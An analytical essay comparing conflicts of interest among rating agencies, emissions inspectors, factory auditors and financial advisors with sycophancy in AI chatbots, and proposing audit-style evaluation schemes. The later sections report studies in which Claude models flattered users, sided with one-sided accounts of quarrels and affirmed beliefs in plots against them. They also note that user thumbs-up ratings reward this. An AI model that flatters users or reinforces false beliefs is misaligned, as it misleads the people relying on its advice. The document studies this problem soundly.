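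Credit rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s, at about the time that cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share, they switched to charging the companies that issue the bonds (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). Investors now get the ratings free and need them to be accurate, but the issuers who pay for them would rather have high ones.

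Issuers of some investments could also refuse a rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes how this worked for structured products, which banks assembled from mortgages and other loans. An agency showed the issuer its proposed rating and typically collected its fee only if the issuer let it publish. An issuer who disliked the rating could try another agency, a practice known as ratings shopping. In 2007 an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in an e-mail that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Many AAA-rated structured products collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

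Shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose that half of all bonds are good and that each agency judges a bond correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If there is only one agency, a bad bond has a 20% chance of a good rating. With two, its chance of getting at least one good rating is:

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%

If the agencies disagree, the issuer publishes the good rating and refuses the other. The bond then has only a 50% chance of being good, because the agencies are as likely to disagree about a bad bond as about a good one. An investor who takes the published rating at face value thinks the chance is 80%. A more careful investor would ask why the bond had just one rating.

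In Bolton and colleagues' model, some investors are careful and others are trusting. Agencies can inflate their ratings, which earns them a fee now but damages their reputation if the bond defaults. Under a wide range of conditions, the market works better with one agency than with two, because the second gives issuers another chance to find a rating that will fool trusting investors. Ratings inflation is worst in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer bonds default.

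In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main agencies to agree that issuers would pay in advance, whatever the rating was. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but an issuer can still keep a bad one unpublished. They therefore also want agencies to publish every rating an issuer has ordered. They add that someone would have to check the agencies' methods, because an agency that has already been paid has little reason to work hard.

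### A third agency enters

Becker and Milbourn studied ordinary corporate bonds, where shopping for ratings should matter much less because Moody's and S&P have a policy of rating essentially all of these bonds in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay. The two agencies dominated the market until Fitch expanded through mergers. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

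Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but its share in air transport, trucking and pipelines rose only from 12% to 15%. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed in industries where Fitch became a serious rival and in those where it did not.

When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies' ratings rose by the equivalent of moving about one company in five up one step. The ratings also became less informative, which suggests that the rise did not only reflect safer companies. They matched the market's view of risk, as shown by bond yields, less closely. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated as speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share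 was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Fitch's growth was unrelated to borrowing or profits in an industry, so the results do not seem to come from Fitch expanding in booming industries. Nor do they seem to come from it expanding where default was hard to predict, because companies' accounts predicted default no less well where Fitch was strong. Shopping for ratings does not explain the higher ratings either, because the bonds that Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two agencies.

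Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition probably weakened rating agencies' incentive to protect their reputations. A strict agency gives up some goodwill from issuers now because it expects its reputation to earn profits later, and a new rival reduces those later profits. Ratings also rose most for heavily indebted companies, which had the most to gain from a more favorable rating.

The finding is disputed. Some unmeasured feature of an industry could have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the data with controls for this kind of problem. With government bonds, a new competitor doesn't always make the other agencies more generous. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a smaller agency,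 DBRS, did.

### When only optimism is punished

Before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech. After the crisis, the US Congress tried to make the agencies more careful. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made it easier for investors to sue an agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly, and for the SEC to impose penalties.

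After the Dodd-Frank Act, agencies became more cautious, but their ratings did not become more useful. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang studied corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012 in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*. Allowing for other differences, the odds that a bond was rated speculative grade were 1.19 times as high after the Act. The odds of a false warning, meaning a speculative-grade rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. This is a crude measure of error, because most speculative-grade companies do not default in any given year.

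Investors' reactions are better evidence that ratings became less informative. Before the Act, a downgrade on average lowered a company's bond price by 1.02% and its share price by 2.46%. Afterwards the falls were 0.65% and 1.25%, while the bond market's response to upgrades did not change. Investors apparently realised that some downgrades now reflected the agency's fear of lawsuits more than news about the company.

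The agencies might have become stricter without the Dodd-Frank Act, since the crisis had embarrassed them. However, Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic conditions and found no similar change around the 2001 recession in industries where Fitch had a small market share. The changes after Dodd-Frank were also largest in those industries, where Moody's and S&P had the most valuable reputations to protect.

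This probably happened because the penalties applied to only one kind of mistake. An agency can expect lawsuits if it gives a high rating to a company that then defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating for a company that survives. Too much caution still does harm. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies with no rating. A law that penalized AI companies when their chatbots encouraged bad plans, but never when they discouraged good ones, would create the same imbalance.

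Another provision made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies responded by refusing to let their ratings be used. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for structured products.

Making ratings less important may be a better way to reduce shopping. Dodd-Frank also required regulators to stop relying on ratings. *The Game Changer* reports that after the Act, companies near the investment-grade line were less likely to pay for a third rating, usually Fitch's. The third rating had often broken ties between Moody's and S&P.

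### Drivers who want to pass

In New York State, drivers choose which private garage carries out their annual emissions test. The state fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied the market. Garages make far more from repairs and servicing, which came to over $2,200 a year for one popular car model. Failing a car may bring in a repair job, but the garage may also lose a regular customer. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

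Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this means each additional station led to roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passing instead. The first rival had about three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising until a station had about six rivals.

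Areas with many stations might have more skilful mechanics or cars in better condition, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. Some organisations, such as police forces and universities, run stations that test only their own vehicles and have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations did not rise when other stations were nearby.

The rules of the test provided another check. A car's computer keeps a record of faults, which a mechanic can erase without repairing anything. Erasing it also resets several readiness indicators, which stay unset until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with up to two unset indicators, but newer cars were allowed only one, so cheating was harder with newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Better maintenance would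 not explain such a sudden difference between model years.

New stations were stricter than established ones when they had no rivals nearby, but with each additional competitor their pass rates rose about four times as much as established stations' did. They could not attract customers by charging less for the test. Competition had no clear effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. Bennett and colleagues could not prove that any particular test was fraudulent, but all these patterns are consistent with garages being lenient towards customers they feared losing.

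Car emissions inspections resemble AI sycophancy more closely than credit ratings do, because the driver pays for the verdict, receives it and wants it to be favourable. The garage also profits by keeping the customer for years, as a company selling chatbot subscriptions does. But a driver mostly wants the certificate and may not care if it is accurate, since other people breathe most of the pollution. Someone who asks a chatbot about a business plan is more likely to want the truth and to be harmed by a wrong answer.

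Some leniency persisted despite enforcement. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on inspection stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Chile's experience suggests that ending the competition would work better. Barahona, Montero and Skorin, in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, found that misreporting began as soon as inspectors had to compete. Giving each local market to a single inspector lowered approval rates and vehicle emissions without making the service worse. Inspectors could still compete for each market's contract, but no longer for individual drivers.

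In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder counted only one American state that had a licensed private monopoly, while 27 used many private firms and 11 ran the tests themselves.

### Auditors whom factories could not choose

Since 1996, the more polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. To prevent cheating, the rules required auditors to renew their certificates every two years and limited them to three years in a row at the same plant. Auditors could also lose their certificates for false reports.

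These rules achieved little. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing one honestly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. The low price suggests that some auditors did not take all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system, and the rest hired auditors as before.

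The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the selected plants, so a plant could not look for a lenient one. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew their measurements might be repeated, but not where.

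In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system. The results for airborne particles were striking. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but the re-checks put 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously, with 73% falling just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced this by about 23 percentage points:

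28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4%

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for serious violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants.

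Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped. They also argue that the parts depended on one another. A factory could bribe an auditor who was paid a flat fee if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would achieve less if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. Even the full package did not end false reporting, since suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

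The bonuses usefully rewarded auditors for accuracy, whereas Dodd-Frank's penalties mainly gave rating agencies a reason to avoid being too generous. But an accuracy bonus requires a good independent measurement for comparison, and nobody can take one for a bond two weeks after it is rated.

### When another judge helps

Hong and Kacperczyk found that competition seems to have reduced bias among stock analysts. Evidence from car inspections, and more tentatively from credit ratings, suggests that competition increases it. The table shows the main differences between these markets and personal advice from a chatbot.

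| Verdict | Who chooses the judge | Who relies on the verdict | When errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's earnings forecast | The analyst's employer decides which companies to cover | Investors | Within months |
| Corporate bond rating | Moody's and S&P rate nearly all bonds, but issuers decide whom to pay | Investors and regulators | Often only after years |
| Car emissions test | The driver | The state | Rarely |
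| Factory audit in Gujarat before the trial | The factory | The regulator | Rarely |
| Chatbot's personal advice | The user | The user | Rarely |

A company cannot dismiss an analyst who works for somebody else, and each new analyst gives investors another forecast to compare with the company's results. A new inspection garage gives drivers another place to go, but nobody gets a second opinion about the same car. A strict garage therefore loses customers without anyone learning that it was right.

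Corporate bond ratings fall between these cases. Fitch's ratings appeared beside those of Moody's and S&P, so investors could compare them. But many bonds get their first rating ten or even 20 years before they mature, and one default does not prove that a rating was wrong. Becker and Milbourn suggest that their results differ from those for analysts because feedback is slow and issuers pay for the ratings.

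A second chatbot could help a user find problems with her plan or help her avoid hearing about them. If she asks both chatbots the same neutral question and reads both answers, one may raise an objection that the other left out. But if she switches to the second because the first criticised her plan, she is acting like a driver who takes a car to a more lenient garage for inspection.

### Assigning evaluators to AI companies

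The Gujarat system could be adapted for firms that test AI models. Each AI company would pay a fixed fee into a fund, and an administrator would assign it a qualified evaluator at random. Another evaluator would repeat a fifth of the test conversations, and the fund would pay more for accurate results. Every result would have to be published, as Bolton and colleagues recommend for credit ratings, so a company could not order several tests and release only the most flattering one.

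Testing a chatbot is easier than auditing a factory in one respect, because an evaluator can do it without warning. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could turn on its pollution controls for the day. However, an AI company might update its model before anyone re-checks the results, so it would have to keep the tested version available.

Re-checking evaluations of chatbots would be harder than re-checking pollution readings. The amount of dust leaving a chimney has a true value, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a chatbot should have challenged a user's account of a quarrel. They may also agree and both be wrong. Accuracy bonuses would be safest for questions with known answers, such as whether the model endorses a common misconception or tells both sides of the same dispute that they are right.

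There are also only a few large AI companies, so random assignment would give less protection than it did among hundreds of plants in Gujarat. No single factory there mattered much to an auditor, but an evaluator might hope for a consulting contract or a job at the company it was testing. Analysts adjusted their forecasts when they covered likely future employers. The fund would therefore need to restrict evaluators' other work for the AI companies. Someone would also have to act on the results, since factories in Gujarat cleaned up under a regulator that could cut off their electricity.

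The same approach could help with the ratings used to train models. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the person who wrote a prompt is the worst judge of a reply that corrects them. With the user's permission, a company could instead send the conversation to a randomly chosen rater with no stake in the answer. It would pay raters a flat fee, have experts re-check some of their ratings, and reward accuracy. This would cost much more than collecting clicks on a thumbs-up button, and a stranger might miss things only the user knows.

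None of these remedies fits a user's own choice of chatbot. Gujarat could assign auditors because the law required factories to have an audit, and the verdict was meant for the regulator. A user seeks advice for herself, so if she found an assigned chatbot too critical, she could open another one or stop asking. Forbidding her to switch would also keep her from leaving a bad advisor. If a central fund paid companies according to how many people used their chatbots, they would still profit by pleasing users. A flat payment would weaken that incentive, but also the incentive to make the chatbot good.

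## Financial advisors whose clients like to be agreed with

Someone who hires a financial advisor is in much the same position as someone who asks a chatbot about a business plan. The client chooses the advisor, relies on the advice, and can take his money elsewhere if he dislikes it. He often already has opinions about how to invest. Many investors, for example, like to buy whichever funds have done best lately, a habit called return chasing that tends to cost them money. The advisor can correct the habit and risk annoying the client, or go along with it.

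For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar trained people to pose as clients and sent them to meet advisors. Some had a return-chasing portfolio, and others had a lot of company stock, which is risky because one firm's troubles can ruin the owner. A third group had no mistake to correct because they held a diversified set of index funds, which follow the whole market and charge very little.

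Advisors first praised the client's existing strategy, but then gave advice that suited their own income. They encouraged return chasing and recommended actively managed funds, whose managers pick shares and charge higher fees. They did this even when clients already had good, low-fee portfolios. Advisors had a financial reason to correct the mistake of holding company stock, because a client who sold it had money to put into funds. Mullainathan and colleagues concluded that advisors failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced those that earned the advisors money.

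The clients with index funds help separate flattery from salesmanship, because an advisor who only wanted to please them would have told them to change nothing. Advisors pushed expensive funds instead, so the bias towards pleasing whoever paid them seems to have been stronger than the bias towards pleasing the client when the two conflicted. With return chasers, both motives favoured agreement, so their visits cannot show which one mattered. A company that earns its money from chatbot subscriptions has no fund to sell, so it has less incentive to have the chatbot praise a user's strategy and then recommend a different one.

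Schoar later told the US Congress that honest advisors may struggle to compete if many clients know little about finance, because less scrupulous advisors can attract those clients with exaggerated claims.

### Advisors who took their own advice

Some advisors may simply have believed in expensive funds. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) tested this by looking at how advisors invested their own money. Its records came from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013 and covered 3,276 advisors with personal portfolios and almost 490,000 clients.

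Advisors made the same mistakes with their own savings as their clients did. They traded often, chased returns and did not diversify enough. Their own funds charged an average of 2.43% a year, compared with 2.36% for their clients' funds. After fees and an adjustment for risk, both groups trailed passive benchmarks by about three percentage points a year.

Advisors probably didn't buy expensive funds just to persuade clients to do the same. Clients could see an advisor's portfolio only if he chose to show it, and advisors kept investing this way after they left the industry. The average advisor would have earned more by copying his clients' investments.

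These results also count against the idea that advisors mostly told clients what they wanted to hear, since each portfolio would then have reflected the client's own tastes. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that the choice of advisor explained more about a portfolio than the client's age, income, risk tolerance and financial knowledge did. They confirmed the advisors' influence by studying clients who had to switch because their advisor had died or retired.

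A market can reward agreement even if every advisor is sincere. The two firms checked little beyond an advisor's licence, so an advisor's survival depended on attracting clients. Advisors with more than 100 clients had a 98.9% chance of surviving another year, compared with 81.2% for those with five or fewer. If clients prefer advisors who share their enthusiasm for last year's winners, sincere enthusiasts will last longest. The study did not test whether clients chose advisors this way.

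Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that removing conflicts of interest may improve advice less than policymakers hope, because it will not change what advisors believe. They do not dismiss conflicts altogether, since their data come from two firms in one country and some advisors may still have put commissions first.

### Warning the client

Making advisors disclose their conflicts of interest is the cheapest remedy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students play a game with jars of coins. Advisors examined each jar closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw it for only about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses.

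One group of advisors also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other advisors earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For half of these advisors, the estimator saw a note in large, bold type explaining this. The table's figures come from Cain's dissertation, which has the same title.

| Average per jar | Advisor gains from accuracy | Advisor gains from high guesses, no warning | Advisor gains from high guesses, with warning |
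|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus advisor's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The warning more than doubled the advisors' exaggeration. Estimators seemed to discount the advice more, but the gap between the advisors' suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50, while the suggestions rose by $4. The researchers suggest that advisors may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

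The jars were an awkward test because people tended to undervalue them. They held $18.16 on average, so the average guess after a warning was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off. Cain's dissertation therefore includes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses, each with the same advisor for four rounds. Advisors who gained from high guesses suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 when they had to write out a warning by hand. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but disclosure still affected earnings much as it had with the coins.

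Other researchers have found that disclosure reduced bias when advisors could gain a reputation or clients could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that clients in these experiments could often tell that an advisor had lied, because he had suggested a value outside the possible range. A real advisor can usually say that he meant well, and may be right. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the distinction is a good one. It fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, in which reputation reduces bias when the truth comes out.

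Deck and Tracy also used coin jars in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, and suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. That may hold for advice about coins, because anyone can count them afterwards, but it probably doesn't hold for most personal advice.

A warning that a chatbot tends to agree with its users would probably do little by itself. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the source of the suggestion wanted them to answer too high, or too low, some got a vaguer warning, and some learned that the number was random. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

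Cain and Banker cite research in which people felt pressure to follow an advisor's advice after a disclosure, because rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could quietly leave. Chatbots may avoid this problem with disclosure, because a user can ignore a reply without offending anyone.

But training could reproduce the exaggeration without the model having any guilt or strategy. If a warning made users discount mild praise, stronger praise might earn better ratings, and training would then make it more common. A company could check this by collecting ratings with and without the warning before changing the product.

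### Taking away the commission

Britain went further than disclosure and banned the commissions that investment companies paid to advisors. The ban was part of the Retail Distribution Review, a reform that took effect at the end of 2012 and also required advisors to be better qualified. Clients had to agree on a fee with their advisor at the start.

Advisors became less likely to favour particular products for the money, according to the *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014), which was prepared for Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and reported by Investment Executive. The review also found that product prices had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions. Companies that had paid little or no commission could now compete on more equal terms.

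Clients did not keep all of these savings, because advisors probably raised their own charges for at least some of them. Fedorova, in *Retail investment fees in UK remain above 2.5% a year*, reports an estimate by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton that the total annual cost of advice and investments fell from 2.86% to 2.56%, a saving of £300 a year for someone with £100,000 invested.

Investment Week reported that some clients decided advice was poor value once the new fees showed them its true cost, but that the FCA had found little evidence that advice had become significantly less available. *The retail distribution review* is gloomier, and says the reform failed to meet the needs of many consumers, a problem known as the advice gap. Both could be right if advisors still had room for new clients but people with small savings didn't think the fee was worthwhile.

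Access later improved. Between 2017 and 2020, the number of adults who had taken financial advice grew by a million, to 4.1 million, and the share satisfied with it rose from 48% to 56%, according to Investment Executive. These figures are weak evidence of the ban's effects, because they start more than four years after it and follow a second set of reforms. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of candour, since a client who chases returns may be very happy with an advisor who encourages him.

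A commission ban removes the outside payer, but advisors still need their clients' approval. If anything, they need it more when client fees are their only income. To see whether the ban made advisors more candid, researchers could repeat the undercover visits in Britain and in a country that still allows commissions. If British advisors no longer pushed expensive funds but still praised return chasing, the ban would have removed the bias created by commissions but not the tendency to agree with clients.

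Most chatbots that charge a subscription are already funded by their users and not by the sellers of products they recommend, like British advisors after the ban on commissions. A similar rule for AI could stop advertisers from paying for recommendations, which matters more as companies put advertising in chatbots. But it would not stop a company from flattering its subscribers, and it could create its own advice gap if companies replaced advertising with fees that poorer users could not afford.

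### Bad records and new jobs

American investors can check a free public database for advisors who have broken the rules, so reputation ought to work well against them. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used this database to follow about 1.2 million advisors from 2005 to 2015. They defined misconduct as including offences such as fraud and unauthorised trading, along with disputes that ended in the customer's favour. About 7% of advisors had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average advisor to commit new misconduct.

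Employers took misconduct seriously. About half of the advisors who committed it lost their jobs by the following year, compared with a normal turnover of 19%. But Egan and colleagues also found that 44% of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year. Of every 100 advisors with new misconduct, the number still advising clients was therefore roughly:

50 + 0.44 × 50 = 72

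Advisors who found new jobs tended to earn less and to join firms that already employed more advisors with records. More than one in seven advisors at Oppenheimer had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

Egan and colleagues suggest that the market has split between firms that use their clean records to attract customers who check and firms that serve customers who don't know that the records exist or how to read them. Misconduct was more common at firms with ordinary retail customers, and in areas with more elderly and less educated people. This pattern fits their explanation but does not prove it, because dishonest advisors may also have been drawn to wealthy retirement areas.

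Flattery would be much harder for this system to catch. A client who loses money to fraud can complain and win compensation, but one whose advisor agreed with a bad idea has little to complain about, so the advisor's record stays clean. Public sycophancy scores are unlikely to drive out agreeable chatbots if public records of proven misconduct don't drive out offending advisors.

### A duty to put the client first

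A fiduciary is legally required to put another person's interests first. Courts treat lawyers and doctors as fiduciaries, but American law has long held some financial advisors to a weaker standard, which only requires their recommendations to be suitable for the client.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, took advantage of differences between American states, some of which impose a fiduciary duty on advisors whom others leave under the weaker standard. They studied sales of deferred annuities, which are contracts that turn savings into later income. The duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. On $100,000 that would otherwise grow at 4% for 20 years, this would be worth about $10,800:

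100,000 × (1.0425²⁰ − 1.04²⁰) ≈ 10,800

The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%, which might mean less choice. Using a model of the market, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the law made bad advice more expensive to give, as intended, but also added costs such as legal advice and paperwork. Critics could argue that it did only the latter. In the simulations, making the duty stricter kept improving the quality of advice.

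There is stronger evidence for fiduciary duty as a corrective than for disclosure or reputation, since customers ended up with better investments. But the duty does not stop all wrongdoing. Egan and colleagues found similar patterns of misconduct among advisors who were already fiduciaries, and warned that extending the duty might not be enough.

A duty of loyalty also does little about sincere mistakes. An advisor who chases returns with his own savings can recommend the same thing to a client without being disloyal. Fiduciaries usually owe a duty of care as well, which requires reasonable skill and effort. This duty would be the better basis for a complaint against an advisor who had never looked at the evidence on return chasing, or an AI company that had never tested its model for sycophancy.

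### Loyalty to a user who enjoys flattery

Some legal scholars have proposed extending such duties to technology companies. Jack Balkin, for example, has argued that companies entrusted with people's personal data should be "information fiduciaries". One obstacle to extending the duties to AI advisors is the common academic view that a fiduciary must have power over someone's property or affairs. A chatbot that only gives advice has no such power. *Advisors as Fiduciaries*, an article in the Florida Law Review, rejects that view. It points out that courts already treat many lawyers, doctors and investment professionals as fiduciaries even though their clients make the final decisions, and argues that this is right for certain advisors.

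The duty would have to fall on the company, because a model has no money to pay damages and does not choose how the company trains it. The easiest case would be a chatbot that recommended a worse product because the seller had paid. A company that released a more agreeable model because it retained users, despite evidence that its advice was worse, would also be putting its own interests first. Internal A/B results could prove this, much as e-mails exposed the stock analysts. (A company might respond by no longer measuring the quality of its advice, so the duty would have to include testing.)

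Flattery that the user enjoys is harder to classify. When someone asks for encouragement before a job interview, a chatbot that provides it is serving that person's interests. A company would be foolish to treat this as a breach, and users would hate the result. But the man who asked about investing $30,000 in a gag gift needed to know the chance of losing it. Although he may have enjoyed the praise, he could not have agreed to the chatbot leaving out a risk that nobody had mentioned.

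The law usually lets a client consent to an advisor's conflict of interest, but only after the client has learned the important facts. By the same reasoning, a user could choose a chatbot that was warm, encouraging and full of compliments, as long as it still mentioned serious objections. After hearing them, he could ask it to drop the subject and help with the plan. If users mainly enjoy validation, as Rathje and colleagues found, companies might lose little business under such a rule.

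A judge deciding whether each reply was loyal would face the same disagreements as the evaluators who grade chatbots. The judge could more practically ask how the company chose the model, including whether it tested for objections the model should have raised but didn't, and what it did when fewer users returned to the more candid version.

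## What AI companies have changed: feedback signals and sources of revenue

A judge who asked how Anthropic looks for flattery could start with the company's published study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or move across the country.

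A Claude model graded the conversations. It looked at whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Since relationships made up 12% of the total, sycophantic conversations about relationships were this share of all guidance conversations:

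0.12 × 25% = 3%

That is a third of the 9%. Often Claude had agreed that an absent partner or friend was in the wrong, or had helped someone to read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. (Staff checked only a small number of the grader's verdicts by hand, so the percentages are approximate.)

People argued back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with 15% on other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But the extra pushback explains very little of the problem. If pushback had the same effect on every subject, the expected rates would be:

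relationships: 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% ≈ 10.9%

other subjects: 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% ≈ 10.4%

That is a difference of half a percentage point, and the actual rate for relationships was 25%. Hearing only one side of the story, which Anthropic also mentions, probably matters more.

Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways real users had put pressure on Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or giving it a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Users who would have enjoyed flattery did not grade the replies at this stage, but an AI grader favours candid replies only as far as its instructions tell it to.

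To test the new models, Anthropic took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had the new ones continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. Models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, which makes it harder for them to stop being sycophantic partway through a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. In one conversation, a user had asked whether their texts were clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected, but Opus 4.7 said the texts were fine and pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

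Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement, because much else changed between the two models. The choice of test conversations may also explain some of it. If some of them were Opus 4.6's failures, a new model could do better on them without being more candid overall, just as a second class of equally good students would do better on the questions the first class got wrong. Anthropic also did not report whether users rated the new models lower or came back less often, which a competitor would want to know before copying the method.

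### Rules that training has to enforce

OpenAI rewrote its published rules six months later. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises them around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision also dropped much of the old guidance on style.

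The new rules are based on faithfulness to intent, but this doesn't resolve the hard cases of sycophancy. Someone who shares a novel may want both praise and a publisher, and a candid reply helps only with finding a publisher. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult choices. He considers the new rules similar in practice to the old ones.

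OpenAI's old rules already prohibited flattery when it released HH. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow its new rules and is exploring ways to train them to do so. Until they do, the rules are mainly useful as a standard outsiders can hold the company to.

### Approval before and after the consequences

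Anthropic has also published evidence of what raw user ratings would reward. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort people's judgment by giving them false beliefs or by letting Claude make their moral judgments or personal decisions.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. With moderate cases of all three kinds included, the rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development. False beliefs usually came from sycophantic validation, and Claude seldom invented facts. In some of the worst conversations, it told people they were right to believe in elaborate plots against them.

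The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training directly on these ratings could therefore make the problem worse.

The share of thumbs-up was well below average, however, once people showed signs of having acted against their own values on Claude's advice, or of having adopted moral judgments that weren't really theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and regretted it. But people who had come to hold false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average.

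Part of this pattern comes from the method. The researchers identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it lower. The result for false beliefs is more informative. Someone Claude has persuaded to believe in a conspiracy doesn't feel misled, so collecting the rating later would not necessarily help.

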